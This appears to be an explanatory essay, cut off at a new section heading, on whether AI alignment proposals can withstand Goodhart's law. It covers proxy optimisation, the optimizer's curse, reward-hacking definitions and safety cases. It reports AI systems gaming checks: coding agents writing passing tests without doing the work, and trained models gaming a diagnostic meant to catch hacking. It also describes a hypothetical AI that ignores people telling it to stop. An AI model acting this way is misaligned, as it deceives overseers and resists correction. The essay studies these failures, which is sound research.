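# Whether alignment proposals can be shown to withstand Goodhart's law

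## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who encountered the effect in monetary policy in the 1970s. The law matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because nobody can specify what people want directly. Designers instead give the system a proxy, such as a score, a collection of human ratings, or a rule for working out the goal, and a capable system then optimises that proxy. Many alignment proposals are said to avoid the resulting problem, and whether anyone can support that claim depends on how the problem arises.

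Suppose a manager wants working software, which is hard to measure. Lines of code are easy to count, and programmers who finish more work ordinarily write more of them, so the manager pays by the line. IBM once did this, according to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, a reference wiki on AI alignment. Such a scheme predictably makes line counts an even worse measure of productivity than they were before.

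The true objective, V, is what the manager wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy, U, is the measurable or learned stand-in that the programmers optimise, which here is the line count. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely they search for options that score well. A programmer under mild pressure spreads one statement over three lines, while one under strong pressure automates the padding. People's wants conflict and shift with circumstances, so for humanity as a whole V may not be a single well-defined function. Most of the argument, however, requires only some standard by which people would judge an outcome bad.

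### Goodhart and the demand for money

In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes how the law came about. Around 1970 he studied the public's demand for money at the Bank of England, and his estimates showed a fairly stable relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, because if the relationship held, adjusting interest rates would be enough to keep the money supply in check.

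The controls ended in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart attributes much of this failure to the change of regime. Banks, now free to compete, offered such high rates on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Narrow money, which banks had not bid up in this way, kept to its old pattern for the time being.

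Other countries had similar trouble in 1972–74, and Goodhart noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. This pattern makes the episode more than a forecasting failure, because there is no obvious reason for a general economic shock to affect the chosen indicator most. However, the evidence is Goodhart's recollection rather than a tabulated test, and he reports that critics at the time had a simpler explanation, that monetary policy had been too loose.

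Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern breaks down when a government tries to rely on it "for control purposes". He wrote this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference, credits his paper with the first reference to Goodhart's law. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

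### The optimizer's curse

Goodhart's banks reacted to the new rules, but a proxy can mislead even when nothing reacts to it, simply because somebody picks the option that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, as likely to be too high as too low, the highest is probably too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. If an item is worth $10 to everybody and each bidder bids $10 plus or minus a random error, the winner probably overbid.

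The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations with three options, about 2 with thirty and more than 3 with a thousand. The chooser is disappointed but no worse off, because the other options were no better. Real damage begins when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

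In an example from Arbital, five actions are truly worth 10 each, and the estimates of their worth have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Five other actions are truly worth −20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the action with the highest estimate will probably be one of the five worth −20.

If the errors are independent, the highest estimate among the five good actions will typically be about 12. A bad action needs an upward error of about 32 to beat that, which is only a third of the error's standard deviation, so each bad action has about a 37% chance of doing so. The chance that all five fail is about 0.63 to the fifth power, or 10%, so a bad action wins roughly nine times in ten. The winning estimate averages close to 100, but the chosen action is worth −17 on average. Picking one of the ten at random would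 do better, averaging −5. Having more actions to choose from makes the problem worse. With fifty of each kind, the chance that a good one wins is below one in a billion.

There is a remedy, which Smith and Winkler also proposed: treat high estimates with suspicion, and with more suspicion where the estimates are noisy. In Bayesian terms, the analyst starts with a prior belief about how good actions generally are, with mean m and standard deviation τ, and then pulls each estimate x back towards m:

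adjusted value = m + k(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. In the example the ten true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. For the reliable estimates k is about 0.98, so an estimate of 12 stays near 12. For the unreliable ones k is about 0.02, and an estimate of 100 shrinks to about −3. A bad action would now need an estimate above 750 to win, which practically never happens. The remedy works.

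The correction works because the analyst knew the right values of m, τ and σ. Suppose she thinks the unreliable estimates have errors of 10 when the real figure is 100. Then k rises to 0.69, an estimate of 100 shrinks only to 68, and a bad action again wins almost nine times in ten. Even if she misjudges just one of the five, that action wins about a third of the time. Arbital points out this weakness. The correction assumes a sound prior and sound estimates of the error, and a search over a very wide space of options will tend to find whichever ones the analyst has misjudged.

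### Goodhart's Curse, and why better information is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, combined the two ideas under the name Goodhart's Curse, by which a strong optimiser of U will in effect search for options where U overstates V. This requires no ill will. U equals V plus the error U − V, so a search for very high U favours options where V is high and options where the error is high, without distinguishing between them. The error may be noise, as in the ten-action example, or equally a mistake in how somebody defined the goal.

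The curse should also get worse as systems become more capable. If a flaw in U affects one plan in a billion, a search through a thousand plans has about one chance in a million of including an affected plan. A search through a trillion plans will include about a thousand of them, and these will rank near the top if the flaw inflates their scores enough. Testing a weak system can therefore reveal little about how a strong one will behave with the same proxy.

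Why not build the system so that it treats U as a mere estimate of V, and improves the estimate as it learns? Arbital agrees that this is the obvious thing to want. The difficulty is that somebody has to specify what the system is estimating. That specification is the formal target, T: the definition of the goal that the system is actually given, including any rule for working the goal out. So there are two gaps where there seemed to be one:

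U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

Learning closes the gap between U and T, because a system that knows more about the world can work out more accurately what its formal target implies. It does not change the gap between T and V, because that gap comes from how the target is defined, and the definition stays the same however much the system learns.

For example, suppose the programmers' manager replaces line counts with "whatever a panel of senior engineers would approve", which is T. A system learns from the panel's past decisions to predict its approval, and that prediction is U. With more decisions to learn from, the prediction improves, even in cases where the panel is easily fooled. In those cases the system accurately predicts the panel's approval, but that approval is a poor guide to whether the work is good.

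Arbital gives a grimmer example, in which designers define human values by reference to human brains in some particular way. While the system knows little about brains, it treats what people say and do as evidence about its target, T, so a spoken warning changes its plans. Later it scans a brain in full detail and works out that the definition implies giving people heroin, because that is what brains, so defined, "maximally want". People shout at it to stop, but it carries on because their shouting no longer gives it any information about T. The definition was wrong from the start, but the error didn't show while the system knew little about brains.

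A designer can write a procedure for correction into T, but the procedure is then part of T's definition, and any flaw in it is part of the gap between T and V. This does not prove that the gap must be large, or that a small gap must end badly. But "the system will learn what we want" is an incomplete answer without an explanation of why the thing it learns about is what we want.

### Four mechanisms

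The curse indicates where to expect trouble, but not how a proxy diverges from its goal. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, distinguished four ways this happens, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. They often occur together, but extra data would help with some far more than with others.

In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score selects partly for noise. Garrabrant gives a simple example in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post he has since replaced. If the true value V and the error are independent and have the same normal distribution around zero, an option that scores 6 has a true value of 3 on average, because on average half of any score is error. More or better measurements reduce the noise and therefore the shortfall. They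 remove it only if the proxy becomes exact, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. It is also the mildest of the four, since in simple cases like this one the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value.

*Extremal* failure happens when the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks at the extreme values that optimisation selects. In Garrabrant's toy example, the proxy U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with all values equally likely, and the goal V equals U except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The correlation between them is 0.994, about as high as any real proxy will get, yet the option with the highest U is one of the two worst as measured by V.

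Whether more data can fix an extremal failure depends on what caused it. Sometimes the model was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range, and more observations or a richer model will help. Sometimes the world works differently at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. Readings from calm days will not reveal this, however many are taken. Only data from the extreme region can, and such data are scarce and, for a powerful AI system, possibly dangerous to collect.

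In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls regressional and extremal failures over-optimisation mistakes that should be avoidable, because people already know what to be concerned about. That seems right for a committee choosing a policy from a short list. It is less reassuring for a system that searches far beyond anything its designers have sampled, since they can know that the proxy breaks down somewhere without knowing where.

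*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on the proxy instead of only observing it. Test scores correlate with learning, but a teacher who alters the recorded scores raises them without improving learning. More records of past pupils will not help, because they show only how scores and learning vary when nobody tampers with either. Experiments can help, since they show how changing the proxy affects the goal. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that the failure does not require ignorance, since the teacher may fully understand how scores and learning are connected and still break the connection by changing the scores.

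AI coding agents now supply thousands of examples. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies Garrabrant's categories, with slightly different definitions, to agents that satisfy an automatic check without doing the work behind it. The paper classifies one class of hollow implementations, containing 2,243 recorded runs, as extremal failure. Its example of causal failure is an agent that is told to add unit tests and writes tests that pass, but skips the development work that normally makes passing tests a sign of correct code. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, a term that also has formal definitions.

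In the *adversarial* case, someone with different goals knows what the proxy is. For example, a programmer who is paid by the line but would rather do nothing writes a script that produces useless code. He can now get a high line count without working, so the count no longer indicates what the manager wants. More data can be almost useless here, because records from before the payment scheme cover people who had no reason to pad their code, and later records cover only the tricks they have found so far. If the manager bans the script, the programmer will find another trick.

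*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of great use, and that "regressional" does not feel like anything the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart's equation failed after banks changed their behaviour under new rules, which fits the causal and adversarial mechanisms far better than it fits random noise. Garrabrant himself names the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the original law. The categories are still useful for judging an alignment proposal, because they help identify which failures it leaves unaddressed. For example, a proposal that relies on more training data addresses noise and an oversimplified model, but not the other mechanisms.

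### A case where optimising the proxy does no harm

Failure is not inevitable. Arbital credits Garrabrant with the standard counterexample, in which the goal V and the proxy U are correlated normal variables. Suppose each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The expected value of V given U is then 0.8 × U, which keeps rising as U rises. Picking the highest U out of a million options gives a U of about 4.9 and, on average, a V of about 3.9. Picking by V directly would give a V of about 4.9, so using the proxy loses a fifth of the possible gain. No other rule based on U alone would do better.

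Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the result to errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average V of the options that score above a threshold keeps growing in proportion to the threshold, while the correlation between U and V among those options falls towards zero. They call this case benign. The top scorers have nearly the same U, so U is little use for ranking them, but as a group they are far better than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found that the correlation fades extremely slowly when the errors are independent and normal, and that further optimisation can be harmful when the errors have heavier tails, which make huge mistakes less rare. A proxy's failure to predict the goal among the best options is therefore not in itself evidence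 that optimising the proxy is harmful.

The ten actions went wrong even though their errors were also normally distributed. Unlike in the harmless case, the errors were much larger for some options than for others, and the options with the large errors were the bad ones. Arbital concedes that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the curse convincingly, and small changes to the harmless case show how much the outcome depends on those conditions. Suppose the two variables are correlated as before, but the only options are those within some large circle around zero. At first, a wider search still finds options with higher U and higher V. If the search goes on long enough, it reaches the edge of the circle near the point where U is highest, and V is zero at that point.

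## What would a proposer have to show?

The harm from optimising a proxy depends on where its errors lie and how far the search goes. The claim that a system is "robust to Goodhart's law" is therefore too vague to test until somebody supplies those details. Engineers have the same trouble with the word "safe". In many industries they deal with it by writing a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A proposer making such a case about Goodhart's law would have to answer seven questions:

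1. What is the formal target, T, and why should anyone think it is close to the true objective, V?
2. Which errors does the claim cover: every error within some tolerance, or only typical ones?
3. How much optimisation pressure does it cover?
4. What loss does it bound, and compared with what: the best possible outcome, the status quo, or a threshold of catastrophe?
5. Can anyone check the premises without already knowing V?
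6. Does the safeguard itself become something to optimise?
7. Does the guarantee still allow the system to do useful work?

### The target and its errors

Evidence that a system will learn T accurately is not evidence that T is close to V. Experimenters face this problem too, because they need a stand-in for V to score their results. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model to score highly on a small reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and used a larger reward model as the "true" reward. They found that enough optimisation could hack the larger model too, so they did not train on it directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation measures.

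*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why it matters which errors a claim covers. An AI system controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The system assigns the same values except that it gives the crash 1.0, so it is right about three of the four outcomes but will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, so a system could be right about 99.9999% of them and still choose a disaster.

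Now suppose somebody showed that none of the system's values was off by more than 0.1. The crash could score at most 0.1 and going straight at least 0.8, so the system would never choose the crash. In general, if U is within ε of V for every option, a is the option with the highest U, and b is the option with the highest V, then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If a proxy is always within ε of the true reward, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many options there are. Such a bound is hard to establish. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one intermediate approach, which is to train a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single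 one. This protects against more errors, but only those that the set includes.

A claim about typical errors may be enough if no single mistake matters much. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot do egregious harm, and high-stakes settings, where they can. Knowing the average error is enough for a system that drafts routine emails, but not for the system at the junction.

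Errors can also come from a planner's model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally describes planners that have the right reward but a flawed model of what their actions will do. Such a planner can prefer the worse of two plans because its model wrongly predicts a better outcome, so a proposer has to account for mistaken predictions as well as mistaken values.

### How much pressure?

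Cross and colleagues represent optimisation pressure by a number, k. At k = 0 the system leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged, and as k grows it concentrates probability on the outcomes to which it assigns the highest value, U. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(kU) and rescales the results to sum to one.

In the junction example, if the crash starts with a probability of one in a thousand and the other three outcomes are equally likely, the expected true value is 0.67 at k = 0. It rises to 0.88 at k = 20, because the system mostly shifts probability towards letting both trains go straight, then falls to 0.62 by k = 50 and 0.01 by k = 100. Someone who tested this system only up to k = 20 would have seen only improvement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a similar but more general result, called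 Goldilocks' law. Under this law, a proxy can improve on the present state when the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, even though a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with the same proxy.

A real system has no parameter k, so a proposer needs a measurable unit of optimisation. Best-of-n, a simple optimisation method, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so n is a natural unit. It also caps the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, at log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for a thousand. But Wahi warns against treating distance as a measure of danger. A small change in behaviour can concentrate on a flaw that was already nearby, while a large one may go in directions where the proxy is accurate.

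### What counts as harm?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a pair of objectives *hackable* if there are two policies, meaning two ways of behaving, such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

U(π′) > U(π) and V(π′) < V(π)

They illustrate it with a robot that cleans a house. A clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot gets one point for each room it cleans.

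| Rooms cleaned | Proxy, U | True value, V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 5.5 |

This pair is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, U rises from 1 to 2 while V falls from 3 to 2.5. Yet a robot that maximises U cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner would like best.

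Skalse and colleagues count any such pair of policies because they make no assumption about the path that training takes, and training may well stop at a poor policy. They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked, so a critic who shows that a proxy is hackable has shown rather little. They also prove that, over all possible policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and those that rank every policy as V does, so a proposer who claims to have an unhackable proxy is claiming a great deal.

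Laidlaw and colleagues compare the result of optimisation with a reference policy, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters, but a policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation requirement excludes cases that nobody would call hacking, such as using −V as the proxy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while other cars wait indefinitely to join it.

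Suppose the household, without a robot, tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, and that this is the reference policy. It achieves an average V of 2.75, and the correlation between U and V is about 0.91. Maximising U gives a V of 5.5, so the proxy is acceptable on this definition.

We can add a ninth option, in which the robot stands by a sensor and triggers it ten times without cleaning anything, so U is 10 and V is 0. The household never does this, so the correlation is still 0.91, but the proxy is now hackable on both definitions. It was already hackable on the definition of Skalse and colleagues, even though maximising U used to give the best outcome and now gives a worthless one. The proxy would still be hackable on both definitions if triggering the sensor also started a fire, making V −40.

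Some cases also fall outside both definitions. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated judge graded written explanations of defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. If that precision is the true reward, the change did not lower it, so it would not count as hacking under either definition, even though most people would call it gaming the score.

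A yes-or-no verdict is clearly not enough, and Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, defines two quantities that measure the size of the loss:

ideal proxy loss = V(best feasible outcome) − V(outcome that maximises U)

actual proxy loss = V(status quo) − V(outcome that maximises U)

In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, but the proxy is happiness alone. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best feasible total is about 6.64. Maximising the proxy drives beauty to zero and gives a total of about 4.25, so the ideal loss, measured from the best feasible total, is about 2.4. The actual loss is measured from the starting point. From (2, 2), worth 4, it is about −0.25, which is a small gain. From (3, 3), worth 6, it is about 1.75. Neth also gives conditions under which each loss is positive.

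A proposer who bounds only the ideal loss may be guarding against the loss of benefits that nobody would miss, and the actual loss is usually more urgent. One way to decide what size of loss is a catastrophe is to fix a threshold in advance. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives the true objective to or below a stated level, which somebody still has to choose.

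Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get from a world whose course had nothing to do with their preferences. (Formally, it is the expected value of a random course of events that is independent of those preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, in the sense that the shortest computer program describes it.) Performance V is then *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

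V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

They explain the idea with the building game Minecraft. Suppose somebody has spent a long time building a city there. If every block in the world were replaced with a random one, the buildings and parks would all be gone, which corresponds to η = 1. But the random world would almost certainly not contain the structures the builder most hates, so it would be far better than the worst possible world. This is appropriate because the usual concern about AI is indifference, not malice.

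The two versions of the robot's trick score very differently on this scale. Suppose the house with its contents scrambled at random is worth −50. The baseline is 2.75, so the full drop is 52.75. The harmless trick loses 2.75 of that, for an η of about 0.05, while the fire loses 42.75, for an η of about 0.81. Marklund and colleagues point out that knowing a pair is hackable under either earlier definition is not enough to tell whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic, and that a single reference policy provides no scale. The reference policy may also be very good, in which case falling short of it need not leave anyone worse off.

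Because the scale measures performance as an expected value, it can miss a small chance of disaster. If a robot had a 99% chance of cleaning every room and a 1% chance of scrambling the house, its expected value would be about 4.9, well above the baseline, so it would not count as catastrophic to any degree. Where the worst outcomes are irreversible, a proposer should therefore bound the probability of those outcomes as well as average performance.

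### Premises, safeguards and usefulness

A valid guarantee may still be useless if nobody can tell whether its premises hold. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive depends on the correlation between U and V under the reference policy. To estimate that correlation, somebody has to judge V for a sample of ordinary behaviour, which is often feasible. The household can look at its own rooms without knowing in advance how bad every possible accident would be.

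Other premises require much more. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a faulty proxy by asking people to compare pairs of behaviours. They prove that, for a variant of their method, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the true value is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. In the house example, the designer would have to know that only the three rooms matter and be unsure only of their weights. If fire matters too and nobody has listed it, the premise is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

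Some proposals depend on the knowledge that was missing in the first place. Neth discusses a proposal to keep changing the proxy so that it always tracks the features to which V is most and least sensitive. This requires measuring how V responds to each feature, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

A safeguard can also fail because the system learns to satisfy it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on models trained for legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features. After training, their answers were wordier, contained more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. The models also gamed a diagnostic score that the researchers had built to catch this kind of hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between shifting effort towards what the evaluator measures and producing work that is harder to evaluate.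 The second would be worse because it degrades the safeguard, but the paper's claims about when it happens are conjectures.

Updating the evaluator does not fully solve the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that when models and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Even an audit that is not used in training can become a target if developers keep submitting systems until one passes. Suppose an audit wrongly passes one bad system in twenty, with independent errors. If developers submit fifty bad systems, the chance that at least one passes is 92%.

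A proposer has to show that a system provides some benefit under the same restrictions that limit its harm, because a useless system can easily be safe. A robot that never moves cannot start a fire, and a proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whatever the true objective is. A reasonable minimum is to beat the baseline value, meaning what people would get without the system.

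### What counts as evidence?

Proof is the best kind of evidence for claims about optimisation stronger than anyone has yet tried, because it covers every case that meets its premises. It doesn't cover other cases, so a theorem about a simplified model with doubtful premises may be worth less than a careful experiment on the real system. Proofs can also have gaps. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about when unhackable proxies exist, though the omission affects only degenerate cases.

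Next, a proposer would have to show an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, because researchers who have this can predict what the system will do in conditions they have not tested. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a safety case in which analysts would understand a model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe without checking every input, though it says researchers were far from being able to produce one.

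Experiments are weaker, since they cover only the pressure that the experimenters applied and depend on their stand-in for V. Most people nevertheless offer them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that safety cases for AI most often consist of conditional claims supported by empirical evidence, frequently without a clear threshold for what is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues object to arguments that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. They note that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because test planes do not crash.

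A good track record is the weakest of the four, because it usually comes from milder conditions than the ones that matter. Skalse and colleagues describe how trust in a proxy can build early in training, while the proxy and the true reward are both rising, before the true reward falls. They also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Researchers have since recorded thousands of cases of it in coding agents.

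A proposer does not have to show that the designers intend to avoid the failure. V is by definition what the designers want, so they intend V whether they succeed or fail. The manager who paid by the line, for example, wanted working software. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and good intentions are about equally common either way. The system's intentions are no better as evidence. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that the gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

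A designer who knows about Goodhart's law will probably take more care, but the evidence is the precautions they take, which other people can examine. Laidlaw and colleagues note that reward hacking can occur even after a great deal of work on the reward, as with the hand-designed rewards of recommender systems. Writing the intention into the goal as "whatever we meant" is not enough either, because the rule for working out what we meant would be another formal target.

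## Does every imperfect proxy fail under enough optimisation?

Some imperfect proxies hold up however hard they are optimised. If the goal and the proxy are correlated normal variables, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the goal. If a proxy is never wrong by more than ε, optimising it gives a result within 2ε of the best possible. Several theorems show that meeting a particular standard, such as counting most of the things people want or agreeing with V almost everywhere, does not guarantee a good result. They do not show that every imperfect proxy is unsafe, although they can sound as if they do. How much they matter for a real proposal depends on the standard, what counts as failure and how far the optimisation has to go.

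### Leaving something out

The simplest imperfect proxy includes some of the things people want and omits the rest. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system with such an objective will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this warning as a theorem.

The model represents the world as a list of features, and people want more of each. Every feature uses limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy U counts only some of the features and rises with each one it counts. The system changes the world gradually, by any route, until U is as high as possible.

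The theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly without changing U, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that U includes. This would raise U, so the state would not be final.

Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers make the proxy out of revenue and engagement quality.

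Suppose that none of the four features can fall below zero, and that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, so V is 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, V rises to its maximum of 20 when all four features reach 5. But U is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. V is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy in their own version of the example, and V eventually fell below its starting level each time.

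The proof assumes that every feature competes with the others for resources, but real features sometimes support each other. A factory owner who maximises output has a reason to keep workers healthy for as long as the factory needs them, even if the proxy doesn't include their health. The theorem therefore applies best to a system that no longer depends on the things its proxy omits.

### When does an omission do harm?

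Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an omitted feature at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, and their second theorem concerns when it is one. The relevant condition is called compactness. Ignoring the floors, it holds if, for every level of value, however low, the set of states that resources allow and that people value at least that highly does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in one feature becomes worth less than the sacrifices needed to achieve it.

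Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if compactness holds, then for any proxy that omits a feature and any level of V, optimisation will eventually push V down to that level or lower, provided that the omitted feature's floor is low enough. They also prove that if compactness does not hold, this is false for at least one incomplete proxy.

Neth gives an example of an imperfect proxy that does not fail. Suppose V = x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which contributes twice as much to V. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises V, wherever the floors on x and y are set. If both floors are zero, the system ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where V reaches its maximum of 10.

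In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where the proxy counts only happiness, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty. Suppose that neither feature can be negative and that the system gives up beauty only when it must to increase happiness. Suppose also that the world starts at (3, 3), which uses only 16 of the 20 available units of resources (2^x + 2^y).

| What the system has done | Happiness, x | Beauty, y | V |
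|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Used up the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Given up one unit of beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Given up two units | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Given up all three | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the system still does it because beauty does not count towards U. If the system starts at (2, 2), it can raise happiness to 4 before it has to sacrifice any beauty. V rises from 4 to 6, then falls to the same 4.25, still slightly above its starting value.

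Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain when a proxy fails, because it holds from both starting points. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and here the floor under beauty is too high for the people who started at (2, 2) to end up worse off. If beauty could fall to −100, V would end at about −96.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition, because it excludes any V with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes states where beauty is arbitrarily low, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. A proxy can still fail for such a V. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. The best state is still at about (3.32, 3.32), and optimising the proxy still drives the world into the corner.

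He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises V, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the start.

Maximising U drives all the omitted features to their lowest possible values. Minimal Balance therefore implies that the result is not the best available, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. V is at most 4.25 when there is no beauty, so the condition holds from (3, 3), where V is 6, but fails from (2, 2), where V is 4.

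These conditions are easier to apply than compactness, since Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance only a view about which states are best. But neither condition measures the size of the loss. Starting from (3, 3), V falls from 6 to 4.25 on the original scale and from 0.998 to 0.986 on Neth's bounded scale, and Actual Balance gives the same result for both.

Actual Balance arguably comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it stipulates that losing the omitted feature leaves people worse off than before. But it also turns a vague worry into a question people can discuss, which is whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss no amount of the measured goods could make up for. Most people would probably say that a proxy such as GDP does. Neth compares the idea to Chesterton's fence, the principle that people should not remove something until they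 know why it is there.

His results still concern only the long run. Neither condition implies how soon the decline begins, and a system with little control over the world may never reach that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if a system could hold every omitted feature constant, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. But the system would then have to protect many things that nobody had listed for it.

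### Counting everything at the wrong rates

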